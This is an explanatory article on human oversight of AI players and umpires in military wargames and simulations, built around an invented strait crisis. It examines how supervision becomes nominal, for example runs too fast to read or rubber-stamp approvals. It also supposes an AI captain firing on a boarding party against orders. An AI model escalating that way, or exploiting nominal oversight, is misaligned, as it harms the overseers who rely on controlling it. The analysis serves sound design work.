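# Human oversight in AI-assisted military simulation: in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop designs

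## Military simulation and where AI now makes decisions in it

Military simulation is the imitation of armed conflict for practical purposes such as teaching officers, testing a plan or deciding which ships to buy. It ranges from two people moving counters across a map to software that simulates a month-long campaign without human control. The modern practice began in Prussia in the 1820s. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) recounts that two officers, von Reisswitz and his son, wrote rules for a tactical game they called Kriegsspiel ("wargame"), and the Chief of the General Staff introduced it to the army. For most of the two centuries since, people made the moves in such games and usually decided the outcomes. Armed forces now give some of those decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Human oversight here means how far a person stays involved in the decisions. The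 person may make or approve each one, watch with the power to step in, or see only the results.

### Wargames and combat simulations

The standard definition of a wargame comes from *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) by Peter Perla, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses in the United States. *Gaming the GIG* (Perla, Lopez and colleagues, 2005) restates it as a model or simulation of warfare, without real forces in action, in which players representing opposing sides make decisions that affect, and are affected by, the flow of events. It identifies "players" and "decisions" as the key words. Perla's 2007 version, which appears in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Definitions*, keeps this interaction between events and decisions but drops the opposing sides, so it also covers one person playing against a computer or six factions with conflicting aims. It also adds the word "human", specifying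 that the decisions are made by "a human player or players".

The meaning of "wargame" has since become disputed. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, which carries a disclaimer that it is not an official NATO publication, also requires people in its definition. If an automated system makes the decisions, the handbook classes the event as computer-assisted analysis. The US Air Force is less strict, and its plans for future "wargames" include AI programs that play one another. The label matters less than the reason for the handbook's rule. If a wargame is valuable because it records what people chose and why, then a run without people produces a different kind of evidence.

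A computer combat simulation can be part of a wargame or run on its own. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes a model, which represents a system or process, from a simulation, which is the execution of models over time. A model might give a radar's chance of spotting a frigate at forty kilometres. A combat simulation steps hundreds of such models forward together and tracks which units have seen, hit or sunk which others. A run is one play of a scenario from start to finish, and software can easily repeat runs with new random draws each time. Chretien (2026), in *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times*, describes doing this with his own logistics game, using AI-assisted coding. Human players could hardly play a scenario a thousand times, and their choices would vary between plays even from the same opening position. The Ministry lists this variation as a limitation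 of wargames and, in the same passage, as the source of their new ideas.

Armed forces also classify simulations by whether the people and equipment in them are real. In a live simulation, real people use real equipment, as when two frigates stage a mock battle at sea. In a virtual simulation, real people use simulated equipment, as when a pilot trains in a cockpit simulator. In a constructive simulation, both the people and the equipment are simulated, as with a battalion that exists only as data. Sandia National Laboratories' *LVC (Live-Virtual Constructive)* defines these categories in nearly the same words as the British handbook, and Kim and Hutto (2025) call the scheme a cornerstone of training, evaluation and mission rehearsal in the US Department of Defense. The scheme has no name for simulated people operating real equipment, which roughly describes a program flying a real aircraft.

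In a constructive simulation, simulated forces do the fighting, but their commander can be a person or a program. An admiral at a desk may order a simulated squadron to sea, and the software then works out the squadron's speed, what it detects and what damage it takes. The software would do the same if the order came from another program. Constructive simulations are the type most often used to support wargames, so they are a convenient place to add an AI player.

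### A crisis over a strait, from question to report

An invented case shows where decisions are made. Blue, conventionally one's own or the friendly side, gets most of its fuel through a narrow strait. Red, the opposing side, holds one shore and announces that its coastguard will inspect every passing ship. NATO Allied Command Transformation divides the work on a wargame into four steps (design, development, execution, and analysis with reporting) and assigns roles to each.

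The sponsor, here Blue's fleet commander, first asks whether the eight escorts in the region can keep merchant ships moving for thirty days without a shooting war. The sponsor owns the problem and agrees with the team on the aim, at most three or four objectives, and how the results will be used. A game director runs the project from then on. The designer decides how much time a turn covers (say two days), which moves players may make, and how to determine the results of those moves. A scenario designer writes the scenario, the background story that explains why Red began its inspections and what forces each side has. The lead analyst decides what to record: delay per tanker, shots fired, and the reasons players give.

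Much of the answer may already be settled at this point. If the scenario gives Red no mines, for example, eight escorts will probably seem like enough. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes using a weak adversary team to make the friendly side look good as an example of confirmation bias, and expects analysts to speak up when they see it.

Next, a developer tests the game with stand-in players and fixes what fails. If the umpires need two hours to settle a single boarding, for example, the rules must get simpler or the days longer. The team then rehearses, with the sponsor or a representative present.

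On the day of the game, a naval captain and two staff officers play Blue, and an intelligence officer who has studied Red's navy leads the Red cell. Red orders two patrol boats to stop a tanker. Blue can see the boats but does not know their orders. Blue could let the tanker submit, turn the tanker back, or send a frigate to block the boats, and it sends the frigate. Only the players make these choices. Facilitators, who keep the game to its rules and timetable, must not steer a player away from a valid move even when they are sure it is a mistake. Red often has less freedom than Blue, because the director may constrain Red to meet the game's objectives.

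Someone must then decide whether the boats trying to board collide with the frigate cutting across them. Deciding such outcomes is called adjudication, and the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes several methods. In free adjudication, an experienced umpire uses professional judgement. In rigid adjudication, a table might give a three-in-ten chance of collision, and a die roll determines the result. Semi-rigid adjudication starts with the table but lets the umpire overrule it. In the consensual method, players and umpires agree on the likely result. Each side then learns what it could realistically know, and the next turn begins. An umpire who rules that the collision drowned three Red sailors has pushed the crisis further than either side intended. The Ministry warns of adjudicators becoming a "dominant player" in this way.

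After fifteen turns the players hold a closing discussion and fill in a survey. The analysts go through the turn sheets and choose which exchanges count as findings. If Blue fired first on turn nine because its captain mistook a boarding party for an attack, the analysts have to judge whether the cause was the rules of engagement, the captain's temperament or a badly drawn map. The game team then writes the report, and the sponsor decides what, if anything, to do about it. In 1902–03 two captains at the Russian naval academy in St Petersburg played out a war with Japan, and the report on their game concluded that the best way to beat Russia's Far Eastern squadrons was a surprise attack without a declaration of war. Japan opened the war that way at Port Arthur in February 1904. Admiral Rozhestvensky had umpired the game but, by the Ministry's account, does not appear to have paid attention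 to its report.

### Where AI takes the decisions

Programs can do any of these jobs, at least in part, and have done some of them for years. The British handbook noted in 2017 that in some wargames the simulation did all the adjudicating, with no human intervention. Software has also long steered units that nobody had time to steer by hand. For example, when Blue's captain orders an escort, code picks the frigate's course. More recently, programs have acted as players, making decisions for a side or its leader.

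The oldest kind is the rule-based program, which follows instructions that people wrote. For example, Red's patrol boat might warn an unknown vessel that comes within five kilometres, then fire if it keeps coming. Anyone can read the rules to find out why the boat fired, but the program can't respond sensibly to a situation its writers left out.

Other programs learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The program plays the simulation many times, receives a score for each run, and shifts towards the choices that scored well. It may find a way through the strait that no officer would have considered. But it learns to maximise only the score, so if the score counts tankers delivered and ignores casualties, Blue will readily sacrifice sailors to deliver more tankers.

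A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has learned from enormous quantities of text to continue a piece of writing. Given a written description of the scenario and Red's aims, it can write an order, a threat, a ruling or a final report. It can therefore play Red's foreign minister, a role with no rulebook or score. Designers can also combine different kinds of program, so that a language model decides what Red wants and rule-based code controls the boats.

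In November 2025 the US Air Force asked industry for AI agents, programs that act without step-by-step instruction, to represent "every entity" in a game and respond in real time. The agents would play against one another, against people, or alongside people on mixed teams. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the Department of the Air Force, said the service plans to apply the same AI tools to Blue and to Red. He also suggested building "personas" of commanders and operators to help represent the fog of war, which he said the service does not really know how to include even on the Blue side. In the strait game, such agents could fill every role from Red's admiral to the tanker's master, but the request and the plan are not evidence of how well they would play.

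The newsletter Wargaming Weekly (2026), in *Am I ready to run NATO after playing these AI-powered solo wargames*, reviews SAGE, a series of AI-powered national security games for a single player. Such a game still counts as a wargame under Perla's 2007 wording, but only because it has one human player.

### What the simulation is for

How much it matters that a person has left the table depends on what the sponsor wants from the game.

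Training games are meant to produce better officers. In a strait game that trains Blue's captain, one program could play Red and another could umpire, provided both behave credibly, but the game is pointless without the captain. *Forging Wargamers*, from Marine Corps University, attributes the benefit of training games to competition, because human rivalry engages players emotionally and they remember their pivotal decisions for the rest of their lives. This claim rests on practitioners' testimony. Perla and colleagues looked for firmer evidence when they studied a course for naval intelligence staff. They found only a limited scientific literature, though the solid part of it pointed to stronger motivation and better retention. None of this evidence establishes whether officers learn as much from losing to a program as from losing to a colleague.

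Research games are often used to study people. *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen* (Schneider and McSpadden, 2026) discusses the games that Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designs to study how people decide when information is incomplete and their assumptions prove wrong. If a program plays Blue, the experiment becomes a study of the program, which may still be worth doing. Research into a radar's detection range, however, needs no player.

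The UK Ministry of Defence estimates that comparing plans is probably the most common use of wargaming in British defence. A headquarters staff plays each of several candidate plans, or courses of action, against an opponent to see where it fails. For example, the staff might compare escorting tankers in convoys with sending them by a longer route. The purpose is to test the plans rather than to train the players. A single run can be misleading, so playing several games with different players or starting conditions supports firmer conclusions. In 2011, British government scientists took a computer simulation, the Peace Support Operations Model, to the coalition headquarters in Afghanistan, where planners used it to test courses of action. It linked military activity to religion, ethnic identity, economic conditions and terrain, but the scientists still brought subject experts into the game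 to contribute knowledge the model lacked.

Force design looks furthest ahead, to the forces a country should build. *Rebuilding the U.S. Air Force for Multi-Theater Conflict* (2026), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a three-day game in June 2026 for which the Mitchell Institute, an American air power think tank, gathered experts to stress a notional US Air Force of 2036. Much of a question like this is physical, involving ranges, stocks and losses, and software is well suited to it. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists, as one sample use of a game's results, loading the chosen plan and forces into a detailed simulation to estimate losses. The case for using people is stronger where no data exist, especially on how an opponent would respond to forces that nobody has built yet. People miss things there too. Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that its players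 had re-enacted the war with Japan in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise.

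## What it means to be in, on or out of the loop of a simulated decision

When Blue's captain sends a frigate to block Red's patrol boats, a person has made a simulated decision, which is a choice inside a game with no direct effect outside it. If a program sends the frigate instead, designers usually describe the captain's remaining role as in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where it had a narrower meaning.

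### From control engineering to weapons

A control loop is a circuit. A sensor measures the temperature of a room, a controller compares it with the setting, a heater switches on, and the sensor measures the warmer room. A person can be part of such a circuit. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to a review of artificial intelligence that M. J. Pedelty wrote for NASA in 1965. Pedelty sorted control systems into closed loops without a human and systems "containing a human in the loop", with no category in between. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an early drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors that shows an intermediate arrangement. A short circuit joins sensor, controller and actuator (the part that moves things), and a longer one runs out to a person who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine.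 Sheridan distinguished this supervisory control from steering a machine directly at a distance.

Simulation engineers use the phrase more loosely, calling any simulation that needs a person to take part "human-in-the-loop". Examples include a flight simulator, or a mock control room where air traffic controllers try out a new procedure on simulated aircraft. The pilot in a flight simulator supplies the behaviour that the engineers want to observe, rather than approving a machine's choices, and no two sessions are quite alike. In the same usage, a computer model that reproduces its results exactly from the same inputs is a human-out-of-the-loop simulation. This older meaning still causes confusion, because a wargame with a single human player can accurately be called "human-in-the-loop" even if programs decide nearly everything else.

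The three-way division became familiar through the debate on autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), produced by Human Rights Watch with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorted robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement. An in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon does so without any human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch wanted a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, in which it included on-the-loop weapons with so little supervision that they were effectively out of the loop. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched these terms to those of the US directive on autonomy in weapons, which refers to "human-supervised" systems instead of loops.

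Official policy rarely uses the phrase "in the loop". *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a discussion card made in collaboration with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, finds it in only one place in US defence strategy and policy, a commitment on nuclear weapons in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Officials use it freely in speech, though. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy telling a Senate committee in 2020 that the armed forces had to move from the human in the loop, "or sometimes 'the human is the loop'", to a human on the loop, so that they could decide "at the speed of relevance".

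### Definitions for a simulated decision

Unlike a weapon's decision, which takes effect when something explodes, a simulated decision takes effect when it changes the game state from which later decisions proceed. For example, once the frigate is between the boats and the tanker, Red must respond to that. The three designs can be defined exactly in terms of when a decision takes effect.

In an in-the-loop design, a simulated decision takes effect only when a person makes or approves it. In an on-the-loop design, simulated decisions take effect automatically while a person watches and can interrupt or change them. In an out-of-the-loop design, no person makes, approves or can interrupt decisions during the run.

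The three designs differ in what happens if the person involved falls asleep. An in-the-loop game stops, because the next move requires human input. An on-the-loop game continues without its human safeguard. An out-of-the-loop game is unaffected, because no person is involved in its decisions.

According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), in-the-loop control suits discrete actions with long periods between them, such as planning a trajectory, because the person needs time to evaluate the machine's recommendations. A supervisory role makes more sense where human decisions may come too slowly and not every action needs approval. An out-of-the-loop agent observes and acts independently, "perhaps with some initial guidance from a human operator". On this reading, someone who writes Red's aims before a wargame run and then leaves the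 room has given initial guidance and is out of the loop.

Simulation also allows a kind of intervention that weapons do not. Software can save the game at every turn, so a supervisor who notices a mistake on turn nine can restore turn eight and have Red choose again. This is a strong form of interruption, and it belongs to the on-the-loop design while the run is still going. After the run has ended, going back to turn eight starts another run, and the person who orders it is choosing between results.

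Wilson and colleagues doubt that there is a loop here, and they think the metaphor is a poor one for decision systems generally. In a robot, information flows from the sensors and instructions flow back to the actuators, but a system that recommends, say, whom to treat first has no such return path. Wargames are a partial exception because the interaction in Perla's definition is a return path. Red's order changes the strait, and Red then sees the changed strait. The objection does hold for the work after the runs, since an analyst who picks twelve runs out of a thousand for a report sends nothing back into them.

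### Which decision, at which level, in which stage

Even with exact definitions, no one can give a whole wargame a single label, because it contains many decisions. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?* illustrates this with an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and releases the missile, which flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar, finds the target and works out how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop for the decision to launch but out of it for the guidance to the target. DiNapoli makes the same point with a car that has adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop for driving and on the loop for keeping a distance from the car ahead. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still label it differently.

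One turn of the strait game can include all three kinds of decision. Suppose Blue's captain orders the frigate to block the boats, which is an in-the-loop decision. Code then picks the frigate's course and speed, with no human in the loop. A language model rules on whether the vessels collide, and that ruling is on the loop because play continues on it unless an umpire steps in. Calling the whole game "human-in-the-loop" would be accurate only for the captain's order.

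People most often leave out command level when they describe a human's place in the loop. A fleet commander decides whether to escort tankers at all, a ship's captain decides whether to fire, and a helmsman decides how hard to turn. If people hold only the top position, every decision below it may be automatic. The arrangement can also change during play, for example when a tired captain hands the escorts over to a program on turn six. The British card warns that rigid classifications become less useful as involvement changes during an operation.

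The stage at which a decision is made also matters. Giving Red no mines is a decision made at the design stage, and choosing which runs to report is one made at the selection stage. Both can determine the answer the sponsor gets, but neither is a simulated decision, because nobody makes it inside the game. The card has a separate term, "after-the-loop", for human review and feedback once an operation is over. It also lists "over-the-loop" for strategic oversight without detailed control, and "beside-the-loop" for partnership. These extra terms reflect a real difficulty but don't remove it, because each still needs a named decision. A usable description would be more like "an officer approves each of Red's orders at fleet level during the run; programs make all choices below that level, and nobody can interrupt them."

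### Levels of automation

Loop position is distinct from level of automation, which is how much of a given function a machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because they thought automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. De Rosa applies the four functions to wargames in a chapter of the report by SAS-139, a NATO research group on analytical wargaming.

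In the strait game, acquiring information means establishing which vessels Blue can see. Analysis means judging from the plots, for instance, that two patrol boats will reach the tanker in twenty minutes. Choosing means deciding to send the frigate rather than issue a warning or retreat, and carrying out means moving the frigate in the simulation. In one version of the game, the captain studies the raw plots and thinks of using the frigate without help. In another, a program filters the plots, predicts a boarding and recommends the frigate, and the captain presses "approve". Both are in-the-loop designs by the definition above, since no order takes effect without the captain. But in the automated version, if the program has left a third patrol boat off the map as unimportant, the captain approves the order based on an incorrect picture of the situation.

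The four functions are useful because the loop label records only who must approve a choice before it is carried out, not who found the facts or framed the options.

For the choice of action, Parasuraman and his co-authors use a ten-level scale based on earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level one the computer offers no help. At level four it suggests one course of action, and at level five it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level seven it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it informs the person. At level ten it decides everything and ignores the person. Levels one to five therefore correspond to in-the-loop designs, level six is clearly on-the-loop, and level ten is out-of-the-loop. Levels seven to nine could be on or out of the loop, depending on whether a person who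 learns of an action can still interrupt what follows.

More automation does not always mean less human control, although the scale can give readers that impression. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In one hypothetical game, a program plays all of Red's moves but must get a person's consent before any first use of force. In another, an officer steers Red's boats by hand while a program decides when they fire. The first game automates far more decisions but gives the person more say over whether the crisis becomes a war.

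### Who does each task

Decisions in a wargame are part of larger tasks, which can also be divided between people and programs. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, list four such tasks, taken from a 2020 dissertation by E. M. Bartels: preparing the game, playing it, adjudicating it and interpreting it. Their software, Snow Globe, lets AI, people or a combination do each task. The examples in the table come from the strait.

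| Task | A person does it | AI does it | Both do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing | A designer writes the reasons for Red's inspections | A language model writes the scenario from a short prompt | The model drafts and the designer strikes out what is implausible |
| Playing | A naval captain commands the escorts | A program chooses Red's moves | An officer hears several AI advisers, then gives the order |
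| Adjudicating | An umpire rules on the collision | A model writes the outcome from both sides' plans | A model proposes a ruling and an umpire accepts or replaces it |
| Interpreting | Analysts read the turn sheets | A program summarises a thousand runs | A program finds the runs that ended in shooting and analysts read those |

Three options for each of four tasks make 81 combinations, only one of which involves no people. In nine, AI alone plays and adjudicates, whatever people do before and after. "Automated wargame" could mean any of these nine, or many of the others. Armed forces have begun to try the mixed arrangements. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes Frontlines of Rasputitsa, a wargame experiment in November 2025 that brought AI into all aspects of the game simultaneously to find out whether teams of people and AI were viable.

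The table records who does the work, but that isn't enough to describe oversight. "AI does it" could mean that someone is watching the program and can stop it, or that it runs overnight unattended. "Both do it" is also ambiguous. An umpire who must accept each ruling is in the loop for all adjudication, while an umpire who handles boardings and leaves missile hits to the model is in the loop only for boardings.

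### Five hard cases

In the first design, a human plays Blue's captain and gives every order, and a language model adjudicates the results. The captain is in the loop for Blue's moves. Humans are out of the loop for the rulings, unless someone has the power to overrule them as they are made, in which case that person is on the loop. People will naturally call this a human-in-the-loop game. That may be good enough for a training event, where the captain's choices are what matter, but it is a poor description if the sponsor wants to know whether the crisis leads to war. The model can rule that three Red sailors drowned in a collision the captain meant as a warning, without any human deciding that outcome.

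When an umpire must approve an AI player's moves, the arrangement looks like the reverse, and formally the umpire is in the loop because Red's boats stay where they are until the umpire agrees. Facilitators let human players make valid mistakes. An umpire who treats an AI player the same way will check whether the boats have enough fuel to reach the tanker, but not whether Red's admiral would ever send them. The umpire then controls only the validity of the move, while the AI still chooses it. An umpire who may also reject moves as out of character has more control but becomes close to a co-player of Red, so the analysts should record the rejections as moves.

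In *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking*, Heckmann reports a proposal by Tim Barrick, the director of wargaming at Marine Corps University, for games in which the player might issue an order at the level of a three-star general while AI commands the tactical units. In the same article, Colonel George Schreffler of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory insists that a human "always has to give the orders to the machine". The two statements are compatible, because a person gives the large order and programs give the hundreds of small ones that follow from it.

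This design is in the loop at the general's level and out of the loop below it, or on the loop if the general can see the units' choices in time to countermand them. Delegation is not a problem in itself, since real generals do not approve the course of each frigate, but it matters when the sponsor's question depends on decisions made at the lower level. Suppose the general orders the units to keep the tankers moving and avoid a shooting war, and an AI captain then fires on a boarding party. No person made the most important decision of the game. If the captain had been human, the analysts could at least have asked for the reason.

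A run with a pause button that ends before anyone can read it is the easiest of the five cases to misclassify. It looks like an on-the-loop design because it has a supervisor and a means of interruption. But a run of fifteen turns at 600 words a turn produces 9,000 words, which take 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Hogan and Brennen ran an automated tabletop exercise in under a minute, where a small group of people would need twenty minutes or more. At that speed, the run would end while the supervisor was still reading the first turn. The supervisor can't make meaningful use of the button, so the run is out of the loop, by the same reasoning that Human Rights Watch applied to weapons with nominal supervision. This is easy to fix because simulated events can be delayed. Slowing the run to reading speed would put the supervisor on the loop, and requiring consent before each move would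 put the supervisor in the loop.

The last group, people who only write the scenario and read the results, is by definition out of the loop for every simulated decision. They may still have a very large influence on the answer through the scenario they wrote and the runs they chose to read. DiNapoli cites James Baker's contrary argument, in *The Centaur's Dilemma*, that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. That would put a human in the loop of every system, so the term would no longer distinguish one design from another.

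### Whether a run without people is a wargame

Some practitioners would not call a run without people a wargame. De Rosa holds that analytical wargaming, which aims to answer a question, needs a person by definition, in line with the rule in the NATO Allied Command Transformation handbook. Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* goes further. It accepts that a learner can take real lessons from a game against an AI opponent, but says a game must have a human opponent to count as analytical wargaming. The newsletter bases this on the wargamer Paul Vebber's view that analytical games exist to elicit information from players.

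Hogan and Brennen largely accept the definition. Their own requires "one or more human players", and they concede that a fully automated game should technically be called a "simulated wargame". They call this a semantic distinction and say they will not be overly concerned with it. They want to use automation to play a game many times and see the range of possible outcomes, and the name makes no difference to that.

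De Rosa's rule guards against a substitution that a sponsor might not notice. A commander who reads that the staff "wargamed" the convoy plan a thousand times will picture people around a table. Adding one word, to make it "simulated wargame", prevents the misunderstanding. But the definition cannot show that the thousand runs are worthless, or even that they are worse than a game with players for the question at hand. One inattentive lieutenant playing the tanker's master among forty AI agents would also satisfy it, while changing almost nothing about the evidence.

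### The charge of false assurance

The bored lieutenant is an example of what DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks is wrong with loop language. DiNapoli makes four complaints. The loop is hard to identify and delimit. The language sets no standard for the quality of human involvement, so a person who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on counts as much as one who understands the situation. It draws attention away from the people who designed and tested the machine. It also defines the position of humans relative to the machine, when the machine should be subordinate to them. DiNapoli calls the phrase misleading to the extent that it implies meaningful involvement where there is none.

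The examples are mostly from real operations. The US Army's C-RAM system detects and shoots at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but typically has little time to do so. The upstream complaint is based on the case of the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

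Wilson and colleagues make a similar charge about civilian systems, which they call "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. This is a reason not to assume that a decision was better because a person was involved. It does not show that people make no difference, and probably few of the systems studied resembled a wargame.

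In simulation, the loop is still hard to delimit in the case of the general, for which DiNapoli offers a close analogue. In 2022 the US Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, compared a pilot directing uncrewed aircraft to someone calling plays, and it is unclear whether calling a play puts a person in the loop for that play. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would count a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. In a wargame, though, most of this disagreement disappears once someone specifies the decision and its command level. The same is true when a human plays and an AI adjudicates, where the false assurance comes from applying a label that fits the moves to the outcome as well.

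The complaint about quality is correct for the umpire who approves an AI player's moves, and naming the decision does not resolve it. Two umpires with identical powers over the same decision are both "in the loop", even if one reads each order against Red's aims and the other clicks through forty in a row. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whom DiNapoli draws on, list nine roles for a human in the loop, from correcting errors to being a "warm body" whose job the arrangement preserves, and the phrase can describe any of them. The pause button is a milder example of the same problem. An on-the-loop design requires that a person *can* interrupt, and a strict reader will deny that the supervisor can, but a sponsor who sees "human supervision" on a slide is unlikely to read it that strictly.

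"Out of the loop" understates the role of the people who write the scenario and read the results. The term can hardly give false assurance of oversight, since it means there is none, but it can make the thousand runs seem neutral, as though nobody's choices had shaped them. The complaint about upstream people helps correct that impression. The complaint that the loop puts the machine at the centre applies least well to simulation, because it rests on the conviction that decisions to kill must remain with humans, and a simulated decision kills nobody. The machine is also the proper focus of research on how an AI player behaves.

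DiNapoli would replace the loop with a test of meaningful human control, based on whether a person can still understand and shape the system's outcomes. The proposal concerns targeting, and the article explicitly makes no argument about training and other uses, so applying it to wargames is an extension. The part about understanding applies well to wargames. An umpire who approves rulings without thinking would fail it, as would a supervisor who cannot read fast enough to keep up or a player who never learns why the adjudicator ruled that the sailors drowned.

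A responsible person should be able to steer the result of using a weapon. In an analytical wargame, however, it is a problem if a sponsor can steer the result, for example by weakening Red and ordering the runs again. People should be able to shape the particular decisions that the game assigns to them, under rules fixed beforehand, but should not otherwise influence which side comes out ahead.

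## In-the-loop designs: a person makes or approves each simulated decision

The person in an in-the-loop game may either make decisions or approve them. Blue's captain may use a program's advice to decide what to order, or the program may choose an action for the captain to approve. The game's log could look the same in both cases, but the captain's control over the outcome differs.

### One turn, decided and approved

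Red's two patrol boats are closing on a tanker. Suppose first that the captain decides. The captain studies the plot and asks an AI adviser how long the boats will take to arrive and how Red has reacted to escorts on earlier turns. The captain's choice of questions already matters, because asking about Red's missiles instead would give a different picture of the strait. The adviser lists three options. The captain can take one, combine two, or ignore them all and radio the tanker's master to slow down. The wording of the order also affects how much the umpire will have to rule on. "Block them" leaves the distance open, while "stay five hundred metres off and keep the guns pointed away" settles much of the ruling in advance. After the ruling, the captain can still object that no frigate would have come so close, and the umpire may reconsider.

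Now suppose the captain only approves. The program reads the plot, compares options the captain never sees, and displays a single proposal, that the frigate cross three hundred metres ahead of the boats. The captain can change the outcome only at this point, and how much they can change it depends on what happens after a refusal. If the frigate stays where it is, refusing lets Red board the tanker. If the program offers another proposal, the captain can influence the choice by refusing repeatedly, but this is slow and gives no way to say what is wrong. If the captain may write a different order, they can take over the decision at any moment. But writing an order is more work than pressing a button, and by turn twelve a tired captain may stop doing it.

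An umpire can likewise make a ruling or approve one. After a simulated collision involving a frigate, the umpire might ask a program for the ship's turning circle and then decide the outcome, or might read a ruling the program has already written, including the drowning of three sailors, and click "accept".

### Why the player is there

A weapon's operator is there to control force. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the United States and other countries have national policies to ensure human oversight of the use of force. That reason does not apply to wargames, which usually include a person because the game is about that person.

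Some simulations clearly need a person to make the decisions. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes plans for US Marines and other service members to play against an AI-controlled adversary in simulations with drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The need is equally clear in assessment. *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon announced a Joint Warfighter Evaluation in September 2026 for colonels and Navy captains who want a first star. Whatever its format, such a test can't measure candidates who let an AI assistant answer for them.

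*Might Wargaming be Another Instance Where "Anything You Can Do, AI Can Do Better"?* (2024), a preprint on how wargames produce knowledge, contains the most developed version of the argument. It treats a wargame as an immersive thought experiment. Players use what they know to form a mental model of the conflict and choose their moves from it, and those moves are the game's main output. A move is good evidence if it faithfully reflects the player's model. Success is a poor test, because dice may decide it and the same player might choose differently on another day. If the moves matter because people made them, AI can help design, run and analyse the game, but it cannot replace the players.

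Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, reach a similar position from practice at the US Naval War College. They locate the value of wargames in "what people do when the unexpected happens", for instance after a carrier sinks, and in the players' conversations as they work out a response. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, applies the argument to matrix games, in which players propose actions and argue for why they should succeed. Cohen says that professional games model human decisions, so a language model makes little sense as a player unless one expects language models to take over strategic decisions. Human players can hold grudges against the facilitator and forget things in ways that a model doesn't.

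The argument is sound when the principal aim is to assess and improve human decision-making, a premise the preprint states openly. The preprint lists seven uses of wargames. Three concern the decision makers (training and education, decision-making, and command teams), three concern the details of decisions (analysis and research, capability development, and support to operations), and one, decision support, concerns both. The argument is strongest for the first group. It fails for a staff that wants to know whether eight escorts carry enough missiles for thirty days, since a competent program could give the escorts' orders without making the answer less valid. It is partly right about comparing plans, which requires a person only if a plan's success depends on what a person would choose.

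Even in a training game, the argument applies only to the trainee's role, and it is a rather weak reason to have a human play Red's admiral. An American intelligence officer playing a foreign admiral gets tired and bears grudges, but the grudges are the officer's own. Showing that the officer resembles the admiral more closely than a program does would take evidence, beyond the general fact that people behave oddly.

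Cohen's exception is also getting larger. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that US Central Command extensively used the Maven Smart System, which combines data to help identify targets, in the war against Iran. If real commanders increasingly decide with such advice, games that don't give it to players will represent a less and less common kind of decision. That would justify giving the player an AI adviser, but not removing the player.

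Where the argument does apply, a sponsor who wants to learn how people decide needs them to make the decisions, not just approve them. According to the preprint, players can make identical decisions from quite different mental models, which is already a problem for analysts who have only the moves to study. An approval gives them even less information. The captain who consents to the frigate's crossing may have thought it brilliant or merely tolerable, or may have consented for reasons unrelated to its merits.

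In-the-loop designs can still rely heavily on simulation. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, November 2026) describes Global 21, a Naval War College game with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Simulation was central to its adjudication because the objectives required accurate combat results. New simulation tools helped determine which ships had found and tracked which others. Because the simulation needed human decisions as it ran, a few players served as Battle Watch officers, who made tactical choices in place of subordinate commanders. This kept people in the loop at a lower level, but it required extra staff, and the designers had to rethink the traditional pause between turns.

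### Two army colleges check an AI umpire

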